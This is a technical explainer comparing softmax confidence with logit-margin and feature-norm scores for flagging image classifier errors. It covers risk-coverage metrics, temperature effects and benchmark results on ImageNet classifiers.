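# Logit margin and feature p-norm scores as alternatives to softmax probability for flagging classifier errors

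## The task of flagging classifier errors, and how scores are compared

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Even a good classifier gets some inputs wrong, and in most uses nobody has time to check every answer. A confidence score is a number attached to each prediction that helps people decide which ones to check. It is useful to the extent that correct predictions score higher than wrong ones. A hospital can then act on the high-scoring predictions and send the other X-rays to a radiologist.

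For neural networks the standard score is softmax confidence, the largest of the predicted class probabilities (MSP, for maximum softmax probability; some papers call it the softmax response). Two alternatives use numbers that the network has already computed to get that probability. One uses gaps between the logits, the raw class scores, and the other uses the size, or p-norm, of the feature vector from which the last layer computes the logits. P-norms are also used separately to normalize the logits, by dividing them by their own p-norm before scoring. All of these methods add almost no computation, so the main question is whether any of them ranks a classifier's mistakes better than MSP does.

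### From an image to a score

Suppose a small network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, and is given a picture of a cat. Its early layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called the penultimate features, such as (3, 0, 1). For each class, the linear last layer multiplies the features by that class's weights and adds up the products, plus a constant, to get the class's logit. With weights (1, 0, 1) for cat, (0.5, 1, 0.5) for dog and (0, 1, 1) for truck, and constants of zero, the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Cat has the largest logit, so the network predicts "cat".

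Softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so cat gets e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1) = 0.844, dog 0.114 and truck 0.042.

The softmax confidence, 0.844, comes from the end of this path. The max logit is 4, and the logit margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest, is 2. A feature norm comes from one layer earlier, from (3, 0, 1), whose ordinary length is about 3.16. Real networks do the same with longer lists. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 logits, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection.

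### Why only the order matters

In selective classification, the system answers only when the confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the input to a person or an older system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally also lowers selective risk.

Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers selective risk, the error rate on the images a classifier still answers, but not always. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, plotted risk against coverage for several ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. ViT-L/16 reaches a 2% error rate when it answers 61.9% of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL's selective risk stays at 5% or above however few images it answers, and at low coverage the risk increases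 as the threshold rises. Some of its most confident predictions are wrong, and no MSP threshold can remove them without removing nearly all the others.

There are several ways to say what a good threshold rule should achieve. One can put a price on each rejection and on each error, and minimise the total cost. One can cap the selective risk and ask for the highest coverage under the cap, or fix the coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all of these lead to the same kind of rule: answer when the input's probability of error is below a cutoff, reject when it is above, and treat ties at the cutoff separately. (They prove it for general losses, where expected loss takes the place of probability of error.)

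The score therefore need not be a probability. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if, whenever one input has a lower risk than another, the score puts the two in that order. Any proper score gives the optimal decisions once the threshold is adjusted to match. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm keeps the inputs in the same order, so the same decisions remain possible. This is why 0.844, 4, 2 and 3.16 can all serve as scores for the same task, although they are on different scales.

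Practitioners set the threshold using labelled data that the classifier has not trained on. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe the usual practice as picking a cutoff that, for instance, rejects only 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted predictions.

### The metrics, on five predictions

A single threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values. To compare two scores, researchers have several ways to summarise the ranking over all thresholds. Five predictions, ordered from most to least confident, might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

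| Place in the ranking | Prediction | Coverage if the system answers down to here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose five predictions, ranked from highest score to lowest, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The three correct and two wrong predictions form six pairs. Only the pair in third and fourth place is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

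AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues compute it as the average of the last column, which gives (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 = 0.197. Jaeger and colleagues' code instead joins the points with straight lines, which would give about 0.157 for the same five predictions. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing AURC figures from different papers.

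The bigger problem with AURC is that it depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the classifier. Cattelan and Silva point out that an AURC of 0.05 can come from a perfect score on one classifier or a random score on another that makes fewer errors. E-AURC, the excess AURC, tries to correct for this by subtracting the lowest AURC that any ranking could achieve. Here the best ranking puts both errors last, which gives (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 = 0.130, so the excess is 0.067.

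That excess still depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, so Cattelan and Silva added one more step. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, in this case 2/5. NAURC divides the excess by the excess of a random ranking:

NAURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (error rate − best AURC) = (0.197 − 0.130) / (0.4 − 0.130) = 0.25

Zero is perfect and 1 is random. The five predictions above are a quarter of the way from perfect to random.

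*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects to this whole family, arguing that AURC gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. If an error in place k swaps with the correct prediction just below it, AURC falls by 1/(nk), where n is the number of predictions. With 10,000 predictions, a swap at the very top counts 5,000 times as much as a swap in the middle, whereas AUROC counts every such swap equally.

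They also found a case where this changes which method scores better. Of two methods compared on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the one with the better accuracy and AUROC had the worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four of them, among its most confident predictions, were mainly responsible for the worse AURC. When the researchers looked at the images behind both methods' confident errors, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. E-AURC and NAURC have the same problem, since for a given classifier they only shift and rescale AURC.

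Their replacement is AUGRC. At each threshold it counts the predictions that are both wrong and accepted, as a share of all inputs rather than of the accepted ones, and then averages over thresholds. It has a simple formula in terms of AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the five predictions this comes to 0.12. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. AURC may still suit someone who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of predictions, since they have good reason to care about high-confidence errors.

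Replacing MSP with a logit margin or feature norm doesn't change the classifier or its predictions, so accuracy is the same for every score being compared. When accuracy is the same, AUROC and AUGRC always order the scores the same way. AURC, E-AURC and NAURC also always agree among themselves, but the two groups can disagree. For example, the rankings "right, wrong, right, right, wrong" and "right, right, wrong, wrong, right", listed from most to least confident, both have an AUROC of 4/6, but the first has an AURC of 0.297 and the second 0.247.

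### Chow's rule

If the softmax outputs are the true class probabilities, no other confidence score can beat MSP. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If the cat picture really has a 0.844 probability of showing a cat, the prediction "cat" is wrong with probability 0.156, which is 1 minus the MSP. Ranking predictions by MSP therefore ranks them by probability of error, which Franc and colleagues showed to be the optimal ordering.

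Alternatives can therefore help only where errors in the softmax outputs put the predictions in the wrong order. Outputs that are badly wrong as probabilities can still order the predictions correctly. Nobody knows the true class probabilities of real photographs, so testing is needed to find out whether a given network gets the order wrong.

### Error detection, OOD detection and calibration

Error detection, also called misclassification detection or failure prediction, means separating a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Two related tasks use many of the same scores, and people often quote results for one task as if they held for another.

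Jaeger and colleagues use an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears to illustrate how error detection differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which separates inputs like the training data from inputs of another kind. Both tasks call for flagging a photograph of a house number, because it is unlike the training data and any answer the classifier gives is wrong. The tasks differ on an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data. If the classifier correctly says "ape", error detection should accept the answer, but an OOD detector may flag it. They also differ when the classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a bear "ape". Error detection should flag the mistake, but an OOD detector counts as correct if it gives the photograph a high score, because the input is like the training data.

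Whether MSP or the max logit scores better can depend on which images and errors the test includes. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two using a convolutional network (the older standard design for images) trained on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test images, MSP had an AURC of 5.62 thousandths and the max logit 6.38, where lower is better. When they added pictures of unknown classes from another collection, TinyImageNet, and left out the network's ordinary errors, the max logit did better, at 191 thousandths to 198 for MSP.

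A network is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other confidence values. Sorting predictions doesn't require calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows this by simulating two models with identical predictions. The first reports its true probability of being correct, and the second reports 0.9 plus a tenth of that probability, so its confidence is never below 0.9. Over 10,000 simulated predictions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC was 0.82 for both. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but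 its scores can't separate correct predictions from errors.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. With two classes, this leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. With more classes, the ranking can change, because T alters how much the third-placed and lower classes weigh in the softmax, and the effect differs from image to image. Bernhardt and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling cannot affect error detection therefore holds only for two classes. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva cut the NAURC of MSP from 0.440 to 0.196 by choosing T well.

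### How MSP became the score to beat

Two benchmarks from 2022 did much to establish MSP as the baseline. By then researchers had published many scores more elaborate than MSP, but had often tested them only on the kind of problem they were designed for. Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on about a dozen scores across six image data sets, using ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. MSP, either plain or averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes.

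The softmax baselines are sometimes well behind the best method. On CAMELYON-17, a medical image data set, the better of the two baselines had an AURC of 6.93 thousandths with a convolutional network, compared with 4.08 for DeepGamblers, which trains the network to abstain on doubtful inputs. But DeepGamblers did much worse than MSP on several other data sets, and none of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

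The medical benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues came to a similar result with different methods. They tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, and trained all the networks with the same regularisation so that no score had an unfair advantage. None of the nine consistently beat MSP. Combining several networks into an ensemble made the predictions more accurate, but it did not reliably make the remaining errors easier to detect. MSP's AUROC was above 0.75 on every data set, but on most of them it still missed a large share of the errors when the threshold was set to reject 20% of the correct predictions.

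Neither benchmark included logit margins or feature norms, so they provide little evidence about these scores. Jaeger and colleagues did test the max logit. With convolutional networks, it did worse than MSP on five of the six ordinary test sets and equally well on the sixth. Shin and Kim still used MSP as their baseline in 2026.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can lower the measured performance of MSP. A very confident network produces softmax values so close to 1 that the computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, and those tied predictions can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Raw logits have no upper limit, so they don't get rounded to a shared maximum. If a logit score beats 32-bit MSP on a highly accurate network, rounding may be the only reason,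 so it is worth repeating the test in 64-bit before drawing any conclusion.

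## How the logit margin ranks predictions differently from softmax

Softmax confidence (MSP) depends on how far the top logit exceeds each of the others, while the logit margin depends only on how far it exceeds the second-highest.

MSP is e raised to the top logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each logit in turn. Call the top logit minus another class's logit the gap to that class. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its top, and rearranging, gives

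1/MSP − 1 = sum over the other classes of e^(−gap)

The left side shrinks as MSP grows, so the prediction with the smallest sum has the highest MSP. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, the gaps are 2 and 3, the sum is e⁻² + e⁻³ = 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.185, and MSP is 1/1.185, or 0.844. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) write MSP in much the same form when they compare it with margins in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*.

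Each class adds a term to the softmax sum, and the term shrinks quickly as the class's logit falls further below the highest one. A class whose logit is 1 lower adds 0.37, one that is 5 lower adds 0.0067, and one that is 10 lower adds 0.00005. Several hundred distant classes can together add more than a single close rival, but the logit margin doesn't include them.

The number of classes limits how far the two scores can disagree. With K classes and a margin of m, the sum is at least e^(−m), when only the runner-up matters, and at most (K − 1) × e^(−m), when all the other classes tie for second place. So if one prediction's margin exceeds another's by more than ln(K − 1), MSP ranks them in the same order. This threshold is 6.9 for 1,000 classes, 2.2 for ten, and 0 for two.

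### With two classes there is no difference

With two classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the gap between the two logits. MSP rises whenever the margin rises, so the two scores rank predictions identically. The choice between them matters only for classifiers with three or more classes.

Many medical classifiers are collections of two-class classifiers. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to give a separate yes or no for each finding in a chest X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Their confidence score is the absolute decision margin, the distance between a finding's logit and the cutoff for calling it present. If the cutoff is a probability of 0.5, this is the two-class logit margin, and MSP would have ranked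 the decisions the same way.

Chapagai and colleagues tuned a cutoff for each finding instead. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and the network gives a finding a probability of 0.3. The system reports the finding even though "no" has a probability of 0.7, so using the larger probability as the confidence score would measure confidence in the answer the system didn't give. Measuring from the cutoff avoids this. Among positive reports of one finding, the margin still ranks predictions in the same order as the probability, but the order can change across findings with different cutoffs.

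### Two inputs that the scores rank oppositely

Take a classifier with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, and two inputs. For input A, the top logit is 5 and the other 999 are 0. For input B, the top logit is 5, the second is 4, and the remaining 998 are −10.

Input A has a margin of 5. Its sum is 999 × e^(−5) = 6.73, so its MSP is 1/7.73, or 0.13. Input B has a margin of only 1, but its sum is e^(−1) plus a negligible contribution from the other 998 classes, about 0.37 in all, and its MSP is 0.73. The margin puts A well above B and MSP puts B well above A. (The max logit can't separate them, since it is 5 for both.)

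MSP ranks the two inputs correctly if the softmax outputs are close to the true probabilities. Input A might be a photograph so blurred that it could show almost anything. Its top class is about 150 times as likely as any single rival, but there is an 87% chance that one of the 999 rivals is correct. Input B might show one of two similar dog breeds, where the network's first choice is right 73% of the time. The prediction for B is therefore the better one to accept.

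The margin ranks A and B correctly if A's 999 trailing logits are too high for reasons unrelated to the picture. They don't need to be far off. If they should be −2.9 instead of 0, A and B would have the same MSP, and if they should be −5, A's MSP would be 0.957. A's low confidence would then be an artefact of the trailing logits, while B would still have a second class with a logit close to the top one.

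Cattelan and Silva describe this kind of fault as a form of underconfidence in which the network gives too much probability to the least likely classes. Input A is their example, where every class except the predicted one has the same probability. The causes are not settled, but they suspect training methods that use soft labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give a little probability to every wrong class, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. The margin did better than MSP on some of the ImageNet classifiers they tested and worse on others, so neither ranking is right in general.

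### How temperature changes the ranking

Dividing all logits by a temperature T divides all the gaps by T too, so the sum becomes

1/MSP − 1 = sum over the other classes of e^(−gap/T)

Changing the temperature T changes how much one logit close to the top counts relative to many logits far below it. For example, a third input, C, has a top logit of 5 and the other 999 logits at −5, so the gap between the top logit and the rest is twice as large as in input A.

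| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | MSP of C | Order, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.881 | 0.999998 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 0.129 | 0.731 | 0.957 | C, B, A |
| 100 | 0.00105 | 0.00116 | 0.00111 | B, C, A |

The logits are the same in every row and so are the predicted classes, but each temperature gives a different order.

As T falls towards 0, the MSP ranking becomes the margin ranking. Suppose the runner-up is 1 behind the leader and the third class is 2 behind. At T = 1, the runner-up's term is e (about 2.7) times as large as the third class's. At T = 0.1, it is e^10 (about 22,000) times as large. At low enough T, the smallest gap therefore determines the size of the sum, however many other classes there are. The bounds on the sum imply that MSP ranks a pair of predictions the same way as the margin once T is below the difference between their margins divided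 by ln(K − 1). For A and B, that threshold is 4/6.9, or 0.58.

Liang, Peng and Sun derive this limit and show that two other softmax scores share it. One is negative entropy, which is high when the probabilities are concentrated on few classes, and the other uses the sum of the squared probabilities. The margin gives the limiting order directly, without the need to lower the temperature that far, and avoids the rounding ties.

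At the other end, when T is very large, each gap/T is close to 0, and e^(−gap/T) is approximately 1 − gap/T. The sum is then approximately

(K − 1) − (total of all the gaps)/T

The input with the largest total gap therefore has the highest MSP. That total is K times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit, so at high temperatures MSP ranks predictions by max logit minus mean logit. This difference is 4.995 for A, 14.97 for B and 9.99 for C, which gives the same order as the last row of the table. The MSP values in that row are all close to 1/1,000. They would all equal 1/1,000 at an infinite temperature, but at any finite temperature they can still be ranked.

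Ordinary MSP, at T = 1, lies somewhere between these two extremes. In the table its order, C, B, A, is different from both.

With more than two classes, temperature can change how MSP ranks inputs. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, say that temperature scaling improves calibration "without changing the ranking of MSP". Bernhardt and colleagues make a similar claim, but both claims hold only for two classes, where the sum has a single term. The mistake is easy to make because temperature never changes the order of the classes for a single input, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

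The method of choosing T matters too. Cattelan and Silva cut the NAURC of MSP on EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.440 to 0.196 by choosing T to minimise AURC. The usual method, which chooses T to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels, only lowered it to 0.351. A paper that uses MSP as its baseline should therefore report which temperature it used.

### One scale for all inputs, or one for each

Multiplying every input's logits by the same positive factor multiplies every margin by that factor, so the margin still ranks the inputs in the same order. The MSP ranking can change. Doubling the logits is the same as setting T to 0.5, which was enough to move A above B in the table.

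Liang, Peng and Sun demonstrate this with an artificial problem in which a classifier must say which of four round clouds a point came from. The clouds are centred on the corners of a square. The classifier uses the dot products of the point with the four centres as its logits, and no classifier can do better on this problem. They then multiply the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The predictions stay the same, but the risk-coverage curve of MSP changes, approaching the curve of the margin as the factor grows.

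The paper concludes that comparisons between softmax scores are unreliable, because changing the scale of the logits can make maximum softmax probability (MSP) look better or worse, and that no scale between the two extremes is more correct than another. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful even in the paper's own example. The clouds have a variance of 0.15 in each direction, and the true class probabilities work out to the softmax of the logits multiplied by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. At that scale MSP follows Chow's rule exactly, so no other score, including the margin, can beat it. All four factors the paper tests are smaller than 6.7, so the softmax outputs were too flat in every test.

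A real network may not have a scale at which its softmax outputs are correct, and no formula exists for calculating one. The logit margin is attractive because it ranks predictions the same way at every scale and so requires no search for the right one, but that ranking can still be poor.

The margin ranking can change when each input's logits are divided by a different number. Input A has a margin of 5 and input C has a margin of 10, and the gaps between C's logits are exactly double those between A's. Subtracting each input's mean logit and dividing by the length of the resulting vector makes the two inputs' logits identical, so their margins become equal. Dividing C's centered logits by a slightly larger number would have ranked C below A. Dividing each input's logits by their own p-norm in effect gives each input a separate temperature, so it can change the ranking by margin as well as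 by MSP.

### When each score is an optimal test

Chow's rule gives a condition under which MSP is the best possible score. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) get a similar result from a theorem about statistical tests and extend it to the logit margin.

The theorem is the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which concerns the choice between two hypotheses about where an observation came from. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. A rule for accepting predictions can fail in two ways, by rejecting a correct prediction or by accepting a wrong one. The lemma fixes the share of correct predictions that the rule may reject, and identifies the rule that then accepts the fewest wrong ones. That rule accepts an input when this ratio is above a cutoff:

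(how common such inputs are among correct predictions) / (how common they are among wrong predictions)

Any score that puts inputs in the same order as this ratio is optimal in the Neyman-Pearson sense.

For MSP, Heng and Soh assume that the probability of a correct prediction on an input equals the MSP for that input. By Bayes' rule, MSP/(1 − MSP) is then the ratio multiplied by the classifier's overall odds of being correct. Those odds are the same for every input, so MSP and the ratio rank inputs in the same order. If the classifier in the cat example is right 80% of the time overall, its overall odds are 4 to 1. An MSP of 0.844 is odds of 5.4 to 1, so the ratio is 5.4/4 = 1.35, which means that inputs like this one are 1.35 times as common among correct predictions as among wrong ones.

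For the margin they add a second assumption. Write "second" for the softmax probability of the runner-up and "rest" for the total probability of the third class and everything below it. The margin is then

margin = ln(MSP/(1 − MSP)) + ln(1 + rest/second)

The first term is the log of the odds, which gives the optimal order if the first assumption holds. With two classes, rest is 0, so the second term is 0 and the margin is also optimal. With more classes, Heng and Soh assume that rest is much smaller than second. They then state in their theorem that the margin is optimal, but they prove only that it is approximately optimal, because the second term can still vary slightly between inputs and swap the order of predictions that are close together.

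When the assumption fails, the second term's effect on the margin can vary greatly, as inputs A and B show. For B, the second term is 0.0008, so the margin of 1 is almost entirely the log odds. For A, rest is 998 times as large as second, so the second term adds 6.9 to log odds of −1.9, giving a margin of 5.

The first assumption is much stronger than ordinary calibration, because it requires the confidence to be correct for each input, not just on average over many predictions. If every photograph has exactly one right label, the classifier's probability of being right about a particular photograph is either 1 or 0. MSP can't be 0, so a classifier that makes any errors would violate the assumption. The assumption is more realistic when the labels themselves are uncertain, as with photographs that reasonable people would label differently.

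Ordinary calibration gives the weaker result that a cutoff on MSP is the best rule among those that use only the MSP value. A rule that also uses the margin, or other information about the input, might do better. The perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.9 for every input is an extreme case, since almost any other information would improve its ranking.

For the second assumption, Heng and Soh point to the high top-5 accuracy of image classifiers, the share of images for which the right class is among the five largest logits. This is fairly weak support, because a network can have the right class in its top five every time and still give the second to fifth classes equal probability, which makes rest three times as large as second. Even in the cat example, with only three classes, rest is 37% of second, which is arguably not "much smaller".

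A more basic problem with using the theorem to argue for the margin is that, as with Chow's rule, MSP is exactly optimal if the first assumption holds, so the margin can only do better when that assumption fails. Heng and Soh accept that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and they give the margin's invariance to temperature as a reason to prefer it. But if the softmax outputs are wrong only because of a bad temperature, finding the right one would fix them. The margin ranks predictions as MSP would at a temperature near 0, which may also be wrong. Heng and Soh do say that real classifiers don't always satisfy the assumptions, which are meant to clarify what an optimal score looks like, not to set conditions that must hold in practice.

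### Where the margin came from

The logit margin goes back at least to 1990. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Yann LeCun and colleagues described a neural network that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. They used the gap between its top two outputs in deciding which digits to reject. Cattelan and Silva think this may be the earliest practical use of a score computed from the logits for selective classification. According to Liang, Peng and Sun, LeCun and colleagues did not explain in detail why the margin works.

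A similar quantity appears in support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and treat points farther from it as more certain. In 2001 Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer published a version for many classes. Its basic form requires the right class's score to exceed the highest other score by at least 1 on every training example. The right class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the logit margin uses the predicted class instead. Liang, Peng and Sun adapted this score from support vector machines to deep networks, along with a version that first divides each class's logit by the size of that class's weights.

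Neural networks usually train on a different target, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the right class. When the prediction is correct, this loss is

ln(1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−gap))

and the sum is the same one that determines MSP. Liang, Peng and Sun point out that if the runner-up accounts for most of the sum, reducing the loss is nearly the same as widening the margin. That would be true of input B. For input A all 999 rivals contribute equally, and pushing down the runner-up alone would achieve almost nothing.

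Recent papers use different names for the logit margin. Cattelan and Silva call it LogitsMargin; Liang, Peng and Sun call it the confidence margin; and Heng and Soh call it RLog, for "raw logits".

### Close variants

The softmax margin is the largest softmax probability (MSP) minus the second largest, while the logit margin is the log of the ratio of those two probabilities. The softmax margin equals MSP × (1 − e^(−logit margin)), so it reduces MSP by a larger fraction when the runner-up is closer.

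For inputs A, B and C, the softmax margins are 0.128, 0.462 and 0.957, which gives the same order as MSP. Subtracting the second-highest probability matters more when the top two classes are nearly tied. If one input has probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, MSP ranks the first higher, while both margins rank the second higher. With two classes, the softmax margin is 2 × MSP − 1, and all three scores give the same ranking. Temperature can change the softmax margin's ranking, as it can for MSP.

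LogitGap, a newer variant, is the average gap between the top logit and all the others. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* to find images of unknown classes. They had noticed that CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, tends to give images of known classes a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than images of unknown classes.

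The average gap is the difference between the top logit and the mean logit, multiplied by K/(K − 1). That multiplier is the same for every input, so LogitGap gives exactly the order that MSP approaches at high temperatures. This is hard to reconcile with the argument by Liang, Hou and colleagues that LogitGap is guaranteed to do at least as well as MSP above a temperature of 2(K − 1), and that its advantage grows as the temperature rises because softmax loses more information. For 1,000 classes, the guarantee starts at a temperature of 1,998. With logits of ordinary size, the two scores already rank almost all inputs the same way at that temperature. Raising it further brings the rankings closer together, so the advantage must shrink to zero, apart from rounding errors.

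LogitGap also has a version that averages only the gaps between the top logit and those in second to Nth place. The stated reason is that the lowest logits belong to classes unrelated to the image and mostly add noise. With N = 2 this score is the logit margin, and with N = K it is the full LogitGap, so changing N moves the ranking between the same two extremes as changing the temperature does. The method chooses N using up to 100 images of known classes, and simulates unknown classes by mixing the features of known images and adding random noise. An N chosen for detecting unknown classes may not suit flagging a classifier's errors on known ones.

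Between the extremes, however, the two scores weight gaps differently. At T = 1, a class whose logit is already 10 below the top logit adds almost nothing to the softmax sum, so lowering it further barely changes MSP. In a plain average, a gap of 15 counts fifteen times as much as a gap of 1. Input B, which has a close runner-up and a distant tail, scores 1 at N = 2, the lowest of the three inputs. Its score rises to 8 at N = 3, above A's, and to 10.3 at N = 4, above C's as well.

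## When the logit margin beats softmax confidence and when it loses

The largest comparison of the logit margin with MSP, by Cattelan and Silva (2023, revised 2024), covers 84 ImageNet classifiers. The margin ranks errors much better than MSP on many of them and somewhat worse on others. Cattelan and Silva tested every pretrained ImageNet classifier that comes with PyTorch, plus some from a second public collection. They split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at random into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated everything with ten different splits. The raw margin has no settings to tune, so it doesn't use the tuning images.

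### A large gain and a small loss

Cattelan and Silva report detailed results for two networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16. They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because it had the lowest AUROC under MSP in an earlier survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv. VGG16 represents less accurate networks on which MSP already works well. The table gives the NAURC of five scores on each network, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The last column is an average over all 84 classifiers, and higher values are better in that column.

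| Score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 | Average positive gain over MSP, 84 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | 0 |
| MSP, temperature tuned to minimise AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the logit margin cuts NAURC by 56%. On VGG16, it raises NAURC by 12%, a much smaller change but still above the 0.003 difference below which Cattelan and Silva consider changes too small to see on a risk-coverage curve. The margin also improves AUROC on EfficientNet-V2-XL, from 0.773 to 0.860, and worsens it on VGG16, from 0.866 to 0.848.

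The margin's success on EfficientNet-V2-XL depends on both using raw logits and subtracting the runner-up. The max logit is a raw logit without the subtraction, and it does far worse than MSP on both networks. The softmax margin subtracts the runner-up after the softmax, when the low-ranked classes have already affected both probabilities, and it achieves only a small part of the improvement. MSP with a well-chosen temperature does about as well as the margin, as expected, because a low temperature makes MSP rank predictions as the margin does.

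EfficientNet-V2-XL was the worst case in a survey of hundreds of networks, so a typical user should not expect a gain of 0.25 in NAURC.

### What the average gain leaves out

Cattelan and Silva calculate the average positive gain of 0.055 by subtracting the margin's NAURC from that of MSP for each classifier, replacing any result that isn't above 0.01 with zero, and averaging over all 84 classifiers. A classifier on which the margin loses therefore counts the same as one on which it ties.

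The four versions of MNASNet, a small network designed for phones, show the effect. They differ in width, and the number in each name is the width relative to the standard version.

| Network | NAURC of MSP | NAURC of the logit margin | Change | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNASNet 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.008 worse | 0 |
| MNASNet 0.75 | 0.306 | 0.226 | 0.080 better | 0.080 |
| MNASNet 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.018 worse | 0 |
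| MNASNet 1.3 | 0.327 | 0.205 | 0.122 better | 0.122 |

The average positive gain for these four is 0.050, but the ordinary average gain is 0.044. For the study's four DenseNets, an older family of networks, the margin is worse than MSP by 0.013 to 0.018, yet their average positive gain is zero, as if the margin had matched MSP. The measure also does not reflect small gains, such as the margin's 0.008 improvement on the large version of MobileNet-V3.

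Cattelan and Silva leave out the losses because anyone with labelled data can compare the two scores and go back to MSP if the margin does worse. The figure of 0.055 therefore estimates the benefit to someone who makes that comparison and always picks the better score. Someone who replaced MSP with the margin on all 84 classifiers without checking would gain less.

In the study, tuning the temperature of MSP gave an average positive gain of 0.058 with 5,000 labelled images, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.052 with 500. The margin's gain was 0.055 in all three cases, so it was slightly ahead only with 500 images.

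The max logit's average positive gain is zero, meaning it did not beat MSP by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues had likewise found that the max logit never did better than MSP at ranking a convolutional network's errors on ordinary test images.

### Underconfidence

Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause of bad MSP rankings. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up all of its logits by the same factor. Earlier research had found that logits grow during training and that this makes networks overconfident. Cattelan and Silva guessed that a network would make more mistakes on the kinds of input where its logits had grown too large, and that MSP would therefore give those mistakes high scores.

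In the experiments, classifiers that gave a large share of images a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well. Those that gave fewer images such high values tended to rank their errors badly and had the most to gain from a different score. EfficientNet-V2-XL is one of the underconfident networks, meaning its predictions are correct more often than its MSP values indicate.

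The softmax ranking gets worse when the probability a network gives to very unlikely classes varies from image to image for reasons that have little to do with whether the network is right. Underconfidence alone does not worsen the ranking, because only the order of the scores matters.

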